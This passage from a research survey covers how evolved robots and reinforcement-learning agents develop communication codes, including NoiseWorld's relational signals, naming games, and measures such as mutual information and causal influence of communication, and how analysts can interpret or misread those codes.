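A controller can be made readable by writing it as a state machine or as equations. Grouchy, D'Eleuterio and colleagues (2016) used equations in *On The Evolutionary Origin of Symbolic Communication*. In their simulation, NoiseWorld, formulas that use only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division determine every robot's movement and signal. Mutation changes the numbers, variables and operations in the formulas.

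The robots live on 100 islands, 50 to an island. Each has access to its own coordinates, but all it senses of the others is one number, the signal from its nearest neighbour, which does not reveal that neighbour's direction or distance. When two robots come close enough, they produce an offspring and a randomly chosen robot dies, so genomes that help robots meet spread without any explicit score.

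Grouchy and colleagues follow one run in detail, in eras of 100,000 time steps. At era 48, the example robot's equations did not contain the incoming signal at all, so it could not respond to others. Communication began at about era 50. By era 313, a typical robot's rule was

signal = 4.36 × latitude

An observer can decode this signal with one division. If the signal is 8.72, dividing it by 4.36 shows that the sender is at latitude 2.

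By era 600, the robots were reproducing faster, and the signal now depended on the sender's latitude and longitude and on the signal it was receiving. The correlation between signal and latitude had collapsed, so someone who tracked only that correlation would have concluded that the code was breaking down when it was becoming more useful.

A simpler rule with invented numbers shows what this does to meaning. Suppose that each robot follows

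signal = 4 × latitude − 0.5 × incoming signal

and that both robots keep updating their signals until these settle:

| Latitude of A | Latitude of B | Signal from A | Signal from B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.67 | −1.33 | 4 |

Robot A sends 2.67 in both cases, although it is level with B in the first and north of it in the second. Even someone who knows the rule could not use A's signal alone to tell the cases apart. They would need both robots' signals, which always differ by eight times the difference in latitude.

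The evolved code uses the same principle for two dimensions. At first, the robot further north has the larger signal, so it moves south and its partner moves north. As their latitudes converge, both signals grow, but that of the robot further west grows faster and pushes the other's back down. From then on, the larger signal indicates the robot further west, so its meaning depends on how far the exchange has gone.

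A code of some kind evolved in 99 of 100 runs, and nine populations reached this second kind. Their best reproduction rates averaged about 23,900 births per era, compared with 20,000 for populations that used the simpler kind and 7,600 for those without communication. Other populations reversed north and south, or settled on a mainly east-west system. Grouchy and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that eavesdropping may have favoured signals that mean little on their own, since a third robot that hears only one side of an exchange might otherwise reach the partner first.

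Grouchy and colleagues call the second kind of code symbolic because its signals get their meaning from their relation to other signals. An observer who assigned each signal a single meaning would therefore misread the code. The comparison with words is loose, since the robots do not combine signals into new messages, and the researchers themselves call the code rudimentary.

### Names that robots agree on while they work

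Gianduja and NoiseWorld fix the robots' rules before deployment. In language games, the designer instead supplies a procedure for reaching agreement, and the robots settle on a code as they work. *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* describes a very simple one, the minimal naming game. Each robot keeps a list of words for an object. A speaker picks one of its words at random, or invents one if it has none, and sends it to a hearer. If the hearer doesn't know the word, it adds it to its list. If it does, both robots delete all their other words for the object.

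Here is an example in which the words are numbers:

| Event | Robot A's list | Robot B's list |
|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 17, 203 | 88, 203 |
| A sends 17, which B does not know | 17, 203 | 17, 88, 203 |
| A sends 203, which B knows | 203 | 203 |

Repeated encounters of this kind lead a whole population to one word. In the physical-robot version described in *Emergence of Consensus in a Multi-Robot Network* (2016), the speaker broadcasts to everyone in range and only the hearers change their lists, so robot A would still have both words afterwards. According to Cambier and colleagues, messages often collided, which cut games short but also left the robots with fewer words to remember. The robots also got stuck in clumps, which slowed agreement but did not prevent it.

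Cambier and colleagues also describe a foraging swarm in which a robot invents a word when it finds a food source new to it. The swarm ended up with one word for each source, and kept the word for as long as robots foraged there. An observer could therefore tell from the robots' word lists which food sources were in use. But the words did not influence where the robots went, so they were informative mainly to the experimenters. By Hasselmann and Birattari's definition, the words had a sending rule but almost no effect on the receivers' behaviour, apart from changes to the lists.

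In other experiments, words did affect behaviour. In one, they identified a robot's cluster. In another, each word encoded a setting of the program that made robots gather. Robots in large, stable clusters had more neighbours, so their words spread further. Transmission errors occasionally flipped a bit and produced a new setting, so the gathering behaviour evolved as the robots exchanged words. These words are easy to decode because they are also instructions, but they are not arbitrary names. *Cultural evolution of probabilistic aggregation in synthetic swarms* (Cambier, Albani and colleagues, 2021) continued this work.

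Cambier and colleagues propose language games as an alternative to the fixed, task-specific signals that evolve in a simulator. In their example, a swarm's robots link up to cross holes or hills. With a language game, the robots could form and name a new category when they met an unfamiliar obstacle. Robots that join later could learn the existing words from a few encounters, and more advanced games might even produce grammar.

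This is an argument for adaptability, but adaptability makes the swarm somewhat harder to interpret. Cambier and colleagues concede that language games require memory and add complexity to swarms that are already hard to predict, and they call for new methods of analysis. An observer would also have to keep reading the robots' lists during the mission. Even a shared word may not have exactly the same meaning in every robot, because each robot links it to its own sensor readings.

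### When robots remember whom they talked to

In *First Steps Toward a Swarm Robotics Model of Self-Domestication and Language Evolution*, Cambier, Miletitch and colleagues added a memory of individual partners. They simulated 50 e-pucks that foraged from two nests while playing the minimal naming game about a single abstract topic. Each robot has a certain willingness to interact with each of the others, which it updates after every game:

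new willingness = k × (share of games won) + (1 − k) × old willingness

A game succeeds if the hearer already knew the word. The weight k is a tenth of the number of games the pair has played, up to 1. If willingness starts at 0.5, one success raises it to 0.55 and one failure lowers it to 0.45. A robot that declines to interact "attacks" the speaker, which then has to return to its nest.

The rules do not refer to nests, and the robots cannot tell which nest another robot belongs to. But robots from the same nest meet more often, so they agree on a word sooner, which makes them more willing to interact. While the two nests use different words, most games between robots from different nests fail, and these robots increasingly reject one another. With the nests 3 metres apart and a starting willingness of 0.1, the whole swarm could take 16,000 seconds to agree on one word.

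Under the rule, the word names the topic, but a mismatch also reduces contact between the nests, which preserves the mismatch. Someone who knew only the rule would translate the word correctly but miss this second effect. Greater willingness also led to more food, because robots that were rejected less often could search further from home.

In *Emergent in-group bias*, Miletitch and Raviv (2026) examined how general this pattern is. They again gave a foraging swarm partner-specific memory and a changing tendency to interact, without group markers or identity tags. They varied memory size and decay, group size, the robots' initial sociability and the spread of resources. The robots spontaneously developed a preference for members of their own group, and this preference was robust across environments.

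### From one robot to the group

Kuckling describes the central problem of swarm design as prediction. Designers specify what the whole swarm should do but can program only individual robots, so they must work out how local rules will combine, and someone reading a finished controller must do the same.

In the Decision mission, for example, the two-state machine fixes how each robot will respond to a message, but an observer needs simulations or trials to find out how often the message arrives. The arena is about 2.5 metres across, and a message travels 70 centimetres. If the robots were spread evenly, each would have about six others in range, and a message could cross the arena in a few steps. But they all begin by driving away from the light. By the time one of them crosses the white spot in the centre, others may have reached the left-hand wall, about 1.2 metres away and out of range,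 and the sender is now driving away from them. They will turn round only if enough robots are still on the way to pass the message along.

Memory widens the gap, because two robots with identical programs can respond to the same word in opposite ways. In the swarm with two nests, all 50 robots run the same foraging program with three states: exploring, going to the nest and going to a resource. But each robot has its own list of words, and each of the 1,225 possible pairs of robots has its own history of successes and failures. When two robots hear the same word, one can add it to its list while the other drives the speaker home.

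## Learned messages and the measures used to interpret them (2016 to 2026)

Evolution tests whole controllers and copies those that score well. Since 2016, many researchers have instead trained neural networks to communicate by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a controller's weights according to the rewards that follow its actions. Most of these agents have no bodies and exchange symbols in simple games. This simplicity has let researchers check which measures of communication are reliable and identify several wrong interpretations.

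### How an agent learns what to send

A common training rule, called REINFORCE, changes each weight w after a trial by

change in w = α × R × ∂ log π(m | o) / ∂w

Here π(m | o) is the probability that the network sends message m when it observes o, R is the reward, and α sets the speed of learning. The last factor gives the direction of change in the weights w that makes the message more likely. A positive reward makes the agent more likely to send the same message in the same situation, and a negative reward makes it less likely. Mutation, by contrast, changes the weights in random directions.

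Signals are still hard to start, as they are in evolution. Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a small game. The sender sees a digit s₁ and the receiver sees a digit s₂, each either 0 or 1. The sender sends one bit, the receiver chooses an act a, and the reward is

reward = (−1)^(s₁ + s₂ + a)

which is +1 if the sum is even and −1 if it is odd. Until the receiver makes use of the bit, its act is right half the time. The average reward is then 0 whichever bit the sender chooses, so trial and error gives the sender no reason to prefer either one.

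Foerster and colleagues solved this by connecting the sender's output directly to the receiver's input during training. The training program can then calculate how a small change in the message would have affected the receiver's error, and pass that information back through the channel to adjust the sender's weights. This works from the start because even an untrained receiver's output varies slightly with the message. Evolution can't make this kind of correction, because a genome's score doesn't show how a particular signal should have differed.

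During training, the messages are real numbers, and the researchers add random noise to them. Without the noise, a sender could encode information in tiny differences, such as the difference between 0.31 and 0.32. That information would be lost after training, when the program converts every message to 0 or 1.

One test was a riddle about prisoners who enter a room one at a time, in random order, and can leave a light switch on or off. They go free if one of them correctly announces that all have been there. With three prisoners, agents learned to solve the riddle with or without corrections through the channel. With four, agents that had separate networks and learned by trial and error did no better than agents that could not communicate. In another game, two agents each saw a handwritten digit and had to guess the other's after exchanging one bit per step. Agents that learned by trial and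 error failed, while agents that received corrections through the channel learned a binary code for the digits.

Foerster and colleagues could read the three-prisoner code from 1,000 recorded games. After the second day, the switch's position showed whether one or two prisoners had visited the room. But this code was easy to interpret because it used a single bit to distinguish only two possibilities.

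### Codes that work but have no reusable parts

Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, examined codes for 64 objects, each with one of four colours, four shapes and four styles. One agent, the answerer, saw an object. The other, the questioner, was assigned two attributes to report, such as shape and colour, but could not see the object. Each agent sent one symbol in each of two rounds, and the questioner then guessed both attributes.

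The researchers trained the agents on 80 per cent of the objects and tested them on the rest. In every version the agents became perfect on the objects they had trained on, but they differed greatly on new ones:

| Question symbols | Answer symbols | Answerer remembers the first round | Both attributes right, new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | yes | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | yes | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | no | 74.4% |

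Random guessing would score 6.25 per cent. The test set was small, with about 13 objects and six possible tasks for each, or 78 cases. The percentages therefore correspond to 20, 30 and 58 correct answers.

With 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and gave each object its own pair of symbols. Some objects had several pairs; both 14 followed by 31 and 40 followed by 1 stood for a filled red triangle. With 12 answer symbols, the agents combined symbols from the two rounds rather than using one symbol for each of the 12 attribute values, and the second symbol had no meaning on its own.

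Only the most restricted agents developed a compositional code, one whose parts keep their meanings in new combinations. The questioner used X to ask for colour, Y for shape and Z for style. After X, the answer 1 meant blue, and after Y it meant triangle. An observer can write this code down in 15 entries, three for the questions and four for the answers to each, and use them to predict the conversation about an object the agents have never seen. The 64-symbol code would need a separate entry for every object, and those entries would not help with a new one. All three codes earned full reward in training, so the readability came from the restrictions, as it did with Gianduja's modules.

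### Symbols that seem to name objects

A code can also look more like a set of names than it is. Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, trained agents to communicate about photographs of 463 kinds of object, such as cats, apples and cars. A sender and a receiver saw the same two pictures. The sender knew which one was the target and sent one symbol, which the receiver had to use to pick it out.

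The agents succeeded in at least 99 per cent of test games. To find out what the symbols meant, the researchers grouped the objects by the symbol that the sender used most often for each. They calculated purity, the share of objects that belonged to the most common category in their group, using 20 categories such as mammals and weapons. The best version reached 46 per cent purity, compared with about 19 per cent for randomly assigned symbols. Another type of sender used only two symbols, which roughly separated living from non-living things.

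To encourage more general meanings, Lazaridou and colleagues also showed the two agents different photographs of the same two kinds of object. If the target was a dog, the sender might see a Chihuahua and the receiver a Boston terrier. Purity rose by 4 to 7 percentage points in the four comparable versions, which the researchers took as a sign of progress, but its margin over chance fell in three of them, in one case from 15 points to 7.

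Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, repeated both games 100 times each. For every pair of images, they calculated how similar the two were in the sender's internal representation, in the receiver's, and in the image data that both agents received, and then correlated these similarities. In the 96 successful runs of the first game, the sender's and receiver's similarities had a correlation of 0.98 with each other, but each had a correlation of only 0.33 with the input similarities. Two photographs of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the input but −0.27 in the sender's representation, while a cabin in a field and a telephone had a similarity of 0.02 in the input and 0.94 in the sender's representation.

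The researchers also gave trained agents pairs of random number vectors in place of image data. There was nothing to name, but the agents still did well:

| Trained on | Tested on same images | Tested on different images | Tested on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Same images** | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| **Different images** | 98% | 83% | 87% |

A receiver guessing between two inputs would be right 50 per cent of the time. When Bouchacourt and Baroni switched the target from one noise vector in a pair to the other, the sender's most likely symbol changed in more than 99 per cent of pairs. The symbols therefore seem to describe how the two inputs differ, and a list matching symbols to objects would not capture this. *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) compares such codes to hashes, which are short codes that a program calculates from low-level content, perhaps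 even from single pixels.

Bouchacourt and Baroni conclude that the agents do not capture any conceptual properties. This is convincing for the first game but goes too far for the second. Agents that succeed 83 per cent of the time despite seeing different photographs must share some information that correlates with the kind of object. The noise test shows only that the agents can succeed without concepts, since a network may use different features when it is given photographs. Still, the purity score could not reveal any of this, because it measures only how well symbols match categories the researchers chose.

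### Measuring whether a message matters

In the image games, a receiver can beat chance only by using the symbol. Agents that also move and sense their surroundings may succeed without the messages, so the survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) says an analyst should first ask whether the agents use the messages at all. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) divides this question into two parts.

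Positive signalling means that a sender's messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. For observations, the condition is

p(m | o) ≠ p(m) for at least one message m and observation o

Suppose that a robot visits food and poison 50 times each:

| | Lamp lit | Lamp dark |
|---|---|---|
| **At food** | 40 | 10 |
| **At poison** | 10 | 40 |

The robot lights its lamp on 80 per cent of visits to food and 50 per cent of all visits, so it shows positive signalling. This measure doesn't involve a receiver, so the result would be the same if every other robot were blind.

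Mutual information measures the strength of the dependence in bits:

I(O; M) = Σ p(o, m) log₂ [ p(o, m) / ( p(o) p(m) ) ]

Each cell of the table contributes one term:

| Case | Count | p(o, m) | p(o) p(m) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, lit | 40 | 0.40 | 0.25 | +0.271 |
| Food, dark | 10 | 0.10 | 0.25 | −0.132 |
| Poison, lit | 10 | 0.10 | 0.25 | −0.132 |
| Poison, dark | 40 | 0.40 | 0.25 | +0.271 |

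The total is about 0.28 bits, out of a possible 1. A robot that lit up mainly at poison would have the same total, so the total measures how much an observer could learn from the signal, but not what the signal means. Researchers also apply the formula to other pairs of variables. Speaker consistency is the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action, so it can miss a message about something the agent saw earlier. Instantaneous coordination is the mutual information between the message and the other agent's next action.

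Positive listening means that a message changes what the receiver does. Lowe and colleagues compare the receiver's behaviour π with the message and with a blank input, written as 0:

distance between π(o, m) and π(o, 0) > 0

Their definition compares the whole course of behaviour that would follow, but a single act is enough for an example. Suppose that an experimenter puts a robot in the same place 100 times with each input:

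| Input | Approaches | Retreats |
|---|---|---|
| **Lit lamp** | 80 | 20 |
| **Blank** | 50 | 50 |

The probability of approaching differs by 0.3, so the robot listens in this sense. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls positive listening a relatively weak demand and adds a stricter version that accounts for the receiver's sensitivity. Any difference in behaviour satisfies the original condition, even one caused by confusion. A network that always received messages in training may behave oddly when it receives a blank one, much as the robots of Ampatzis and colleagues failed when a sound neuron they did not rely on was fixed at its average value.

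The causal influence of communication (CIC) measures how strongly the receiver's next act depends on the message in a given situation. The experimenter holds the receiver's observation o constant, tries each message, and calculates

CIC(o) = Σₘ Σₐ p(m) π(a | o, m) log₂ [ π(a | o, m) / p(a | o) ]

where p(a | o) is the average probability of act a over all messages, weighted by how often the sender uses each. The result is then averaged over many situations. An example with a receiver that reads the lamp differently on two kinds of floor shows why it matters to hold the situation constant:

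| Receiver's floor | Lamp set to | Approaches | Retreats |
|---|---|---|---|
| **White** | lit | 50 | 0 |
| **White** | dark | 0 | 50 |
| **Grey** | lit | 0 | 50 |
| **Grey** | dark | 50 | 0 |

On each floor, the lamp completely determines the robot's act, so CIC is 1 bit. But if the observer pools the trials from both floors, the robot approaches in half of the trials with a lit lamp and in half of those with a dark one, so instantaneous coordination is 0.

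Instantaneous coordination can also be too high. If two robots see the same wall, one may light its lamp while the other turns away, and the two acts will correlate even if the second robot can't see the lamp. A positive value is therefore sufficient evidence of listening only if sender and receiver have no such common source of information, although Lowe and colleagues list it as sufficient without that condition. CIC avoids the problem because the experimenter chooses the message.

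The basic version of CIC measures only a message's effect on the receiver's next action, so it misses a message that the receiver remembers and uses later. If a sender always gives the same signal, CIC is 0, even if the signal holds a swarm together, as it did in Witkowski and Ikegami's simulation. A high value shows that the message influenced the receiver, but not whether it helped or what it was about.

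### Messages that nobody used

Lowe and colleagues used these measures on pairs of agents that played simple games for points. In each round, both agents saw a table of random payoffs for each agent. They exchanged messages, then chose their actions at the same time. Their interests partly overlapped, so each agent could benefit from knowing what the other was about to do.

The messages looked informative. One agent clearly signalled its next act, and speaker consistency was far higher than for random messages. The researchers then trained new agents whose messages they scrambled: each agent received a random symbol in place of the one the other had sent. No message could now influence anyone, but speaker consistency stayed about the same:

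| Training | 2 acts | 4 acts | 8 acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Normal** | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| **Scrambled messages** | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| **Message output left untrained** | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| **Separate networks for acts and messages** | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

The last two rows show why. An agent's acts and messages came from the same internal layers. For the agent to choose its acts well, these layers had to separate situations that called for different acts, so its messages also differed between those situations, even when the message output was untrained. When acts and messages came from separate networks, most of the correlation disappeared.

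CIC correctly indicated that the messages had little or no effect. By the formula, a message without effect has a CIC of 0, but the minimum of the published values is the natural logarithm of the number of messages (1.386 for four), so the researchers' program must have scaled the probabilities differently. The average CIC exceeded this minimum by 0.022 in the smallest game, 0.005 in the middle one and 0.000 in the largest. The agents had little reason to listen, because a trained network could predict the other agent's act from the payoffs about as well without the message as with it.

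Robots can produce the same false impression, as Wischmann and colleagues found when they blocked the secondary colour in their one-signal populations.

To find out whether communication helps, Lowe and colleagues recommend training agents from scratch with and without a channel, rather than cutting it after training, when the agents may fail only because their input has changed. Floreano and colleagues used this design in their control runs with disabled lamps. A gain in reward shows that the agents use the channel, but no gain doesn't show that they ignore it, because agents trained without a channel may have found another way to do equally well.

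How to interpret a measure also depends on whether it was part of the training. *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a method that directly encourages positive signalling, partly by penalising an agent when its choice of message in a given situation is more or less random than a target. This can help communication start, but a high score for positive signalling is then no longer evidence that the agents found the messages useful.

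### Extracting rules automatically

Most of these interpretations required a researcher to inspect messages by hand. Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont (2026), in *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation*, present an algorithm that does part of this work. It applies to a game in which a speaker describes an image with a row of symbols and a listener picks the image from a set. The analyst first lists attributes of the images, such as shape, and "hyperattributes" derived from them, such as whether both shapes are filled. ASRD then takes four steps:

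1. It groups the messages by the value of one attribute, for instance all messages about images with two circles.
2. Within each group, it looks for positions in the message where the symbol is always the same.
3. If several positions vary together, it treats them as a combination.
4. It discards positions that have the same symbol in every group, because they can't distinguish anything.

Vanderplaetse and colleagues tested it with ten speakers and ten listeners, on two sets of images. One set contains drawings of two shapes in a spatial relationship, with 100 possible combinations. The other contains about 65,000 photographs of people, animals and round objects such as pizzas and wheels. For each set, they tried three ways of feeding image features to the agents.

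They compared the rules with topographic similarity, a common measure of how compositional a code is. It is the rank correlation between how much two images differ and how much their messages differ. The table gives it multiplied by 100:

| Images | Features | Listener correct | Topographic similarity | Rules per speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shapes** | Averaged | 23.5% | 12.6 | 6 |
| **Shapes** | Complete | 36.0% | 21.9 | 8 |
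| **Shapes** | Complete, with special starting weights | 27.4% | 24.4 | 10 |
| **Photographs** | Averaged | 95.4% | 0.1 | 19 to 24 |
| **Photographs** | Complete | 95.0% | 0.2 | 17 to 25 |
| **Photographs** | Complete, with special starting weights | 94.1% | 0.0 | 12 to 17 |

In the first version with shapes, seven of the ten positions never changed, so ASRD reduced each message to three symbols. The first symbol was 12 if both shapes were empty circles. The first two symbols were 12 and 10 if the shapes were empty squares or crosses. A filled square and a filled circle, in either order, gave 10-10-10. No rule involved the spatial relationship, which suggests that the speakers left it out of their messages. An analyst working by hand would have needed much longer to find these patterns.

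But the rules are easier to apply from image to message than the reverse. A message that begins with 12 and 10 fits both the rule for circles and the rule for squares and crosses. Step 2 also requires a symbol to be the same in every message of a group, so it misses a strong tendency if there is a single exception. For this reason, the researchers removed rare messages before analysing the shapes.

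The codes with the clearest structure came from agents whose listeners were usually wrong. With photographs, listeners were right about 95 per cent of the time, but the messages were almost unrelated to the attributes. One speaker used a whole combination of symbols to mean "skateboarding", and no part of it recurred in related messages. Vanderplaetse and colleagues acknowledge that ASRD may work poorly on such codes.

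A more basic limit is that ASRD can find only meanings on the analyst's list. If agents compare low-level features, as Bouchacourt and Baroni found, the right attribute won't be on the list, and ASRD may report a different one that happens to correlate with it. The algorithm also examines only speakers, so its rules are evidence only of positive signalling. It assumes that a code maps messages to meanings, which Zubek and colleagues think has held back the whole field because it neglects how communication guides action. An algorithm of this kind could not have interpreted Grouchy and colleagues' second code, in which the meaning of a signal depended on the other robot's signal.

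### Agents that do not understand themselves

Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *From Grunts to Grammar*, combined messages with movement. Two agents forage on a five-by-five grid, and each sees only the three-by-three block around it. Two items have different scores, but each agent can learn only one of the scores. To succeed, both agents must pick up the higher-scoring item at the same time. Each agent sends one of four symbols at every step. The agents have separate networks and train independently, with no training corrections passed between them through the message channel.

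Two agents that had trained together succeeded in 98.7 per cent of games. When the researchers paired an agent with an exact copy of itself, the pair succeeded in only 6.5 per cent. Each agent had learned to understand its partner's code while sending a different one. An observer who had decoded the messages an agent sent would therefore be wrong to assume that it interpreted the same symbols in the same way when it received them.

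This split disappeared when agents also trained with copies of themselves, and success with a copy rose to 96.8 per cent. It also nearly disappeared in groups of three, where each agent had two partners to understand. Robots evolved as clones always meet copies of themselves, so they would not benefit from a split code.

Fifteen agents were arranged in a ring, and each trained with itself and its two neighbours. The further apart two agents were, the less similar their messages and the less often they succeeded together. A dictionary based on one agent's messages would be gradually less accurate for agents further round the ring.

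To find out what the messages were about, Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier on 3,500 message sequences and tested it on 1,500 others. It recovered the items' positions and scores better than chance. In a second game, in which the agents had to collect items in order of appearance, it also recovered when each item had appeared. The messages therefore carried information about things the agents could no longer see. But successful decoding shows only positive signalling, and a classifier would also decode Lowe and colleagues' unused messages.

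The agents did better than agents trained without messages, which is evidence that they listened to the messages they received. The researchers compared the two groups on games in which both items had high scores, so that neither agent could guess the answer from the score it saw. Agents that could not see each other succeeded in 85 per cent of these games with messages and 40 per cent without. Agents that could see each other but not send messages succeeded in 60 per cent, so some information passed through their movements, as it did between Quinn's robots.

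### Groups that coordinate without messages

Agents can coordinate their movement without signals. In *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards*, Mi, Li and colleagues (2026) trained simulated predators and prey that had no message channel. Prey lost a point when a predator touched them and received a small penalty for moving. They were not rewarded for staying together, but they still formed herds and moved in the same direction.

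The researchers first used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributes to a network's output, and found that the position of the nearest predator had the most effect on how prey turned. The researchers then trained new prey without certain inputs. Prey that could not sense which way their neighbours faced still lined up, so lining up does not require prey to copy one another's headings. Coordination disappeared when prey had no information about relative positions.

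To see how individual responses produced the herd, Mi and colleagues drew an "Agent Response Map". They froze a moment of the simulation, placed a virtual prey, which the other agents could not sense, at each point of the arena, and recorded how the trained network would make it turn. The map changed abruptly along lines where two predators were equally near. Prey on either side of such a line turned in opposite directions to escape, which drove them towards the line. The real prey gathered along these lines and followed them as the predators moved.

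So a herd can form because many individuals respond to the same predators in the same way. The experiment doesn't fully rule out that prey influence one another, because the relative positions the researchers removed could have included those of prey as well as predators. Also, retraining shows what a behaviour requires, which may differ from what the original network used.

The same kind of map could help interpret signals. Floreano and colleagues measured the response to a blue lamp at only one distance. A map with a virtual lamp, or a virtual robot, at every point would show where robots approach, avoid or ignore the light.

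### Swarms that keep learning

Most of the agents described so far stop learning before deployment. *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* (Cazenille, Toquebiau and colleagues, 2025) reviews swarms that keep learning after deployment, without a central computer. Both evolution and reinforcement learning can work this way. In the simplest version, robots send some or all of their network weights to their neighbours, sometimes with an estimate of their own performance. Weights that appear successful spread through the swarm.

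Each robot then has to judge its own contribution to the group's success. Doing this exactly would require testing the swarm with every subset of its members, which means 1,024 subsets for ten robots and more than a million for 20. Robots therefore rely on a local score that the designers choose in advance, or exchange messages to estimate how the whole swarm is doing. If the local score differs even slightly from the group's interest, robots may evolve to benefit themselves at the group's expense, and their signals may become less informative, as in the 2009 experiment by Mitri and colleagues. Evolving a swarm of clones avoids this conflict but requires a central computer.

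Cazenille and colleagues also point out that when agents learn messages only from rewards, nothing ties the messages to features of the world that a person would recognise. One remedy is to train agents to describe what they observe, or to use human words, alongside the main task. Agents can drift from the human meanings as they keep learning, so this training may have to continue too.

An observer of such a swarm has two kinds of message to interpret. A lamp or radio symbol may affect what a robot does next, which a standard CIC test can detect. A set of weights may have no immediate effect but change how the robot responds to every later signal, so an observer who tested the lamp before the weights arrived would have to test it again.

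## Testing what evolved signals carry (2023 to 2026)

An analyst must already know what counts as a message to apply the measures that Lowe and colleagues recommend. This is obvious when agents exchange symbols, but it can be hard to tell with evolved robots, even when their designers gave them a signalling device, because the information may lie in a feature of the signal that nobody planned to record.

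### A signal whose strength meant nothing

*The evolution of behavioral cues and signaling in displaced communication* (Bernard, Wischmann and colleagues, 2023) examined how robots could evolve to communicate about food beyond the range of their senses, as honeybees do with their waggle dance. A simulated sender and receiver moved around a circle that contained a nest and five possible food sites, only one of which held food in any trial. The sender could sense the food on reaching it, but the receiver never could. The sender produced a signal of any strength (amplitude) from 0 to 1, which the receiver detected only while both robots were in the nest.

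Bernard and colleagues evolved 40 populations of 1,000 sender-receiver pairs for 25,000 generations. Each trial lasted 100 time steps. A pair's score was the share of the last 20 steps that the receiver spent at the food, averaged over five trials with the food at a different site each time. They also evolved separate control populations in which the receiver's signal input stayed at zero throughout evolution.

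Receivers in the control populations scored about 0.2. Two-thirds of them went to the same site in every trial, and so found the food once in five trials, while the rest moved slowly across all five sites. With working signals, receivers averaged 0.472, and 68 per cent found the food in at least two trials.

The researchers expected the amplitude to indicate the site, but it differed by only 0.005 on average between trials. To check whether receivers used even this small difference, they replaced the amplitude at each time step with its average over the five trials. The score hardly changed, at 0.471.

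### Information in the timing

The receivers were using the time at which the signal began, how long it lasted, or both. A simplified example shows how the starting time can reveal the site. Suppose that a sender leaves the centre of the nest at its top speed of 20 degrees per time step, turns back as soon as it senses food, and begins to signal when it reaches the edge of the nest again:

| Centre of the food site | Sender turns back at | Sender reaches the nest after |
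|---|---|---|
| 90° | 67.5° | 4.5 steps |
| 135° | 112.5° | 9 steps |
| 180° | 157.5° | 13.5 steps |
| 225° | 202.5° | 18 steps |
| 270° | 247.5° | 22.5 steps |

A receiver that responds to the delay can tell all five sites apart, even if the amplitude never changes.

Bernard and colleagues tested the signal's start time and duration separately. Making the signal start earlier or later than the sender had produced it significantly lowered the score in 38 of the 40 populations. To change the duration, they forced senders to stay in the nest once they had entered it, which lowered the score in 21 populations. Both changes lowered the score in 20 populations. In one population, neither change had a significant effect, perhaps because its receivers could manage with whichever feature remained.

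The timing began as a cue, because senders that found food close to the nest came back sooner whether or not any receiver used this. On average, a population's score rose above 0.2 only 1.4 generations after its senders' timing first varied with the food's location. Selection could then favour senders whose movements made the timing more informative. Biologists call this process ritualisation, and Quinn's robots went through something similar when collision avoidance became a signal.

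In another set of populations, the researchers made senders move at a fixed speed in a fixed direction, so they always reached the nest at the same time. Amplitude codes evolved in all 40 populations and scored 0.510, significantly more than the timing codes. But communication took 42 times as many generations to appear. The average score stayed at 0.2 for almost 800 generations, and individual populations took between 20 and 5,000 generations to exceed it. An amplitude code requires both a new sending rule and a new response, whereas the robots' movements already provided half of the timing code.

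None of the populations with a timing code later switched to amplitude. Bernard and colleagues suggest that a valley of lower scores lies between the two codes, as in the 2007 experiment. The difference in score may not be due to amplitude alone, because the constrained senders also did not have to evolve their own movements.

### What an observer of the amplitude would miss

An observer who recorded only the signal's amplitude would have found almost no mutual information between it and the food site. Fixing the amplitude would have seemed to confirm that the robots did not communicate. Only a comparison with the control populations would have cast doubt on that conclusion, because receivers without signals scored less than half as much.

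The two interventions gave opposite results because setting the receiver's input to zero removed the signal's beginning and end along with its amplitude, while averaging the amplitude left the beginning and end in place. A claim that robots do as well "without the signal" therefore needs to specify which features the experimenter removed.

The timing code is also hard to classify as either a dedicated channel or ordinary movement, because the information arrived through the signalling device but came from the sender's movements. *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related difficulty for agents, which must learn to distinguish signals in others' actions from the effects of ordinary behaviour.

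### Three pairs with the same score

Montes-Gonzalez tested both the presence of a signal and the direction it came from in the 2026 experiment, where three pairs of simulated e-pucks reached similar scores in different ways. The arena was 1 metre wide, and the robots' on-off signals had unlimited range. A pair's score was the average share of a one-minute episode that its robots spent on the food, with no reward for signalling.

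After 150 generations, Montes-Gonzalez chose the best pair from each run and tested it in 100 new episodes with three versions of the signal. In the normal version, signals worked as they had during evolution. In the disabled version, no signals arrived. In the random version, signals arrived when they should but from a random direction.

| Pair | Emits on food | Emits off food | Normal | Disabled | Random direction |
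|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Referential** | 96.3% | 1.3% | 0.588 | 0.460 | 0.353 |
| **Silent** | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.574 | 0.571 | 0.566 |
| **Beacon** | 82.5% | 99.8% | 0.600 | 0.103 | 0.203 |

In the referential pair, a signal means roughly "I am on the food". Disabling the signal reduced the share of episodes in which both robots were on the food from 86 to 53 per cent. The robots in the beacon pair emitted almost continuously when away from food and with short breaks when on it, so each could usually tell where the other was.

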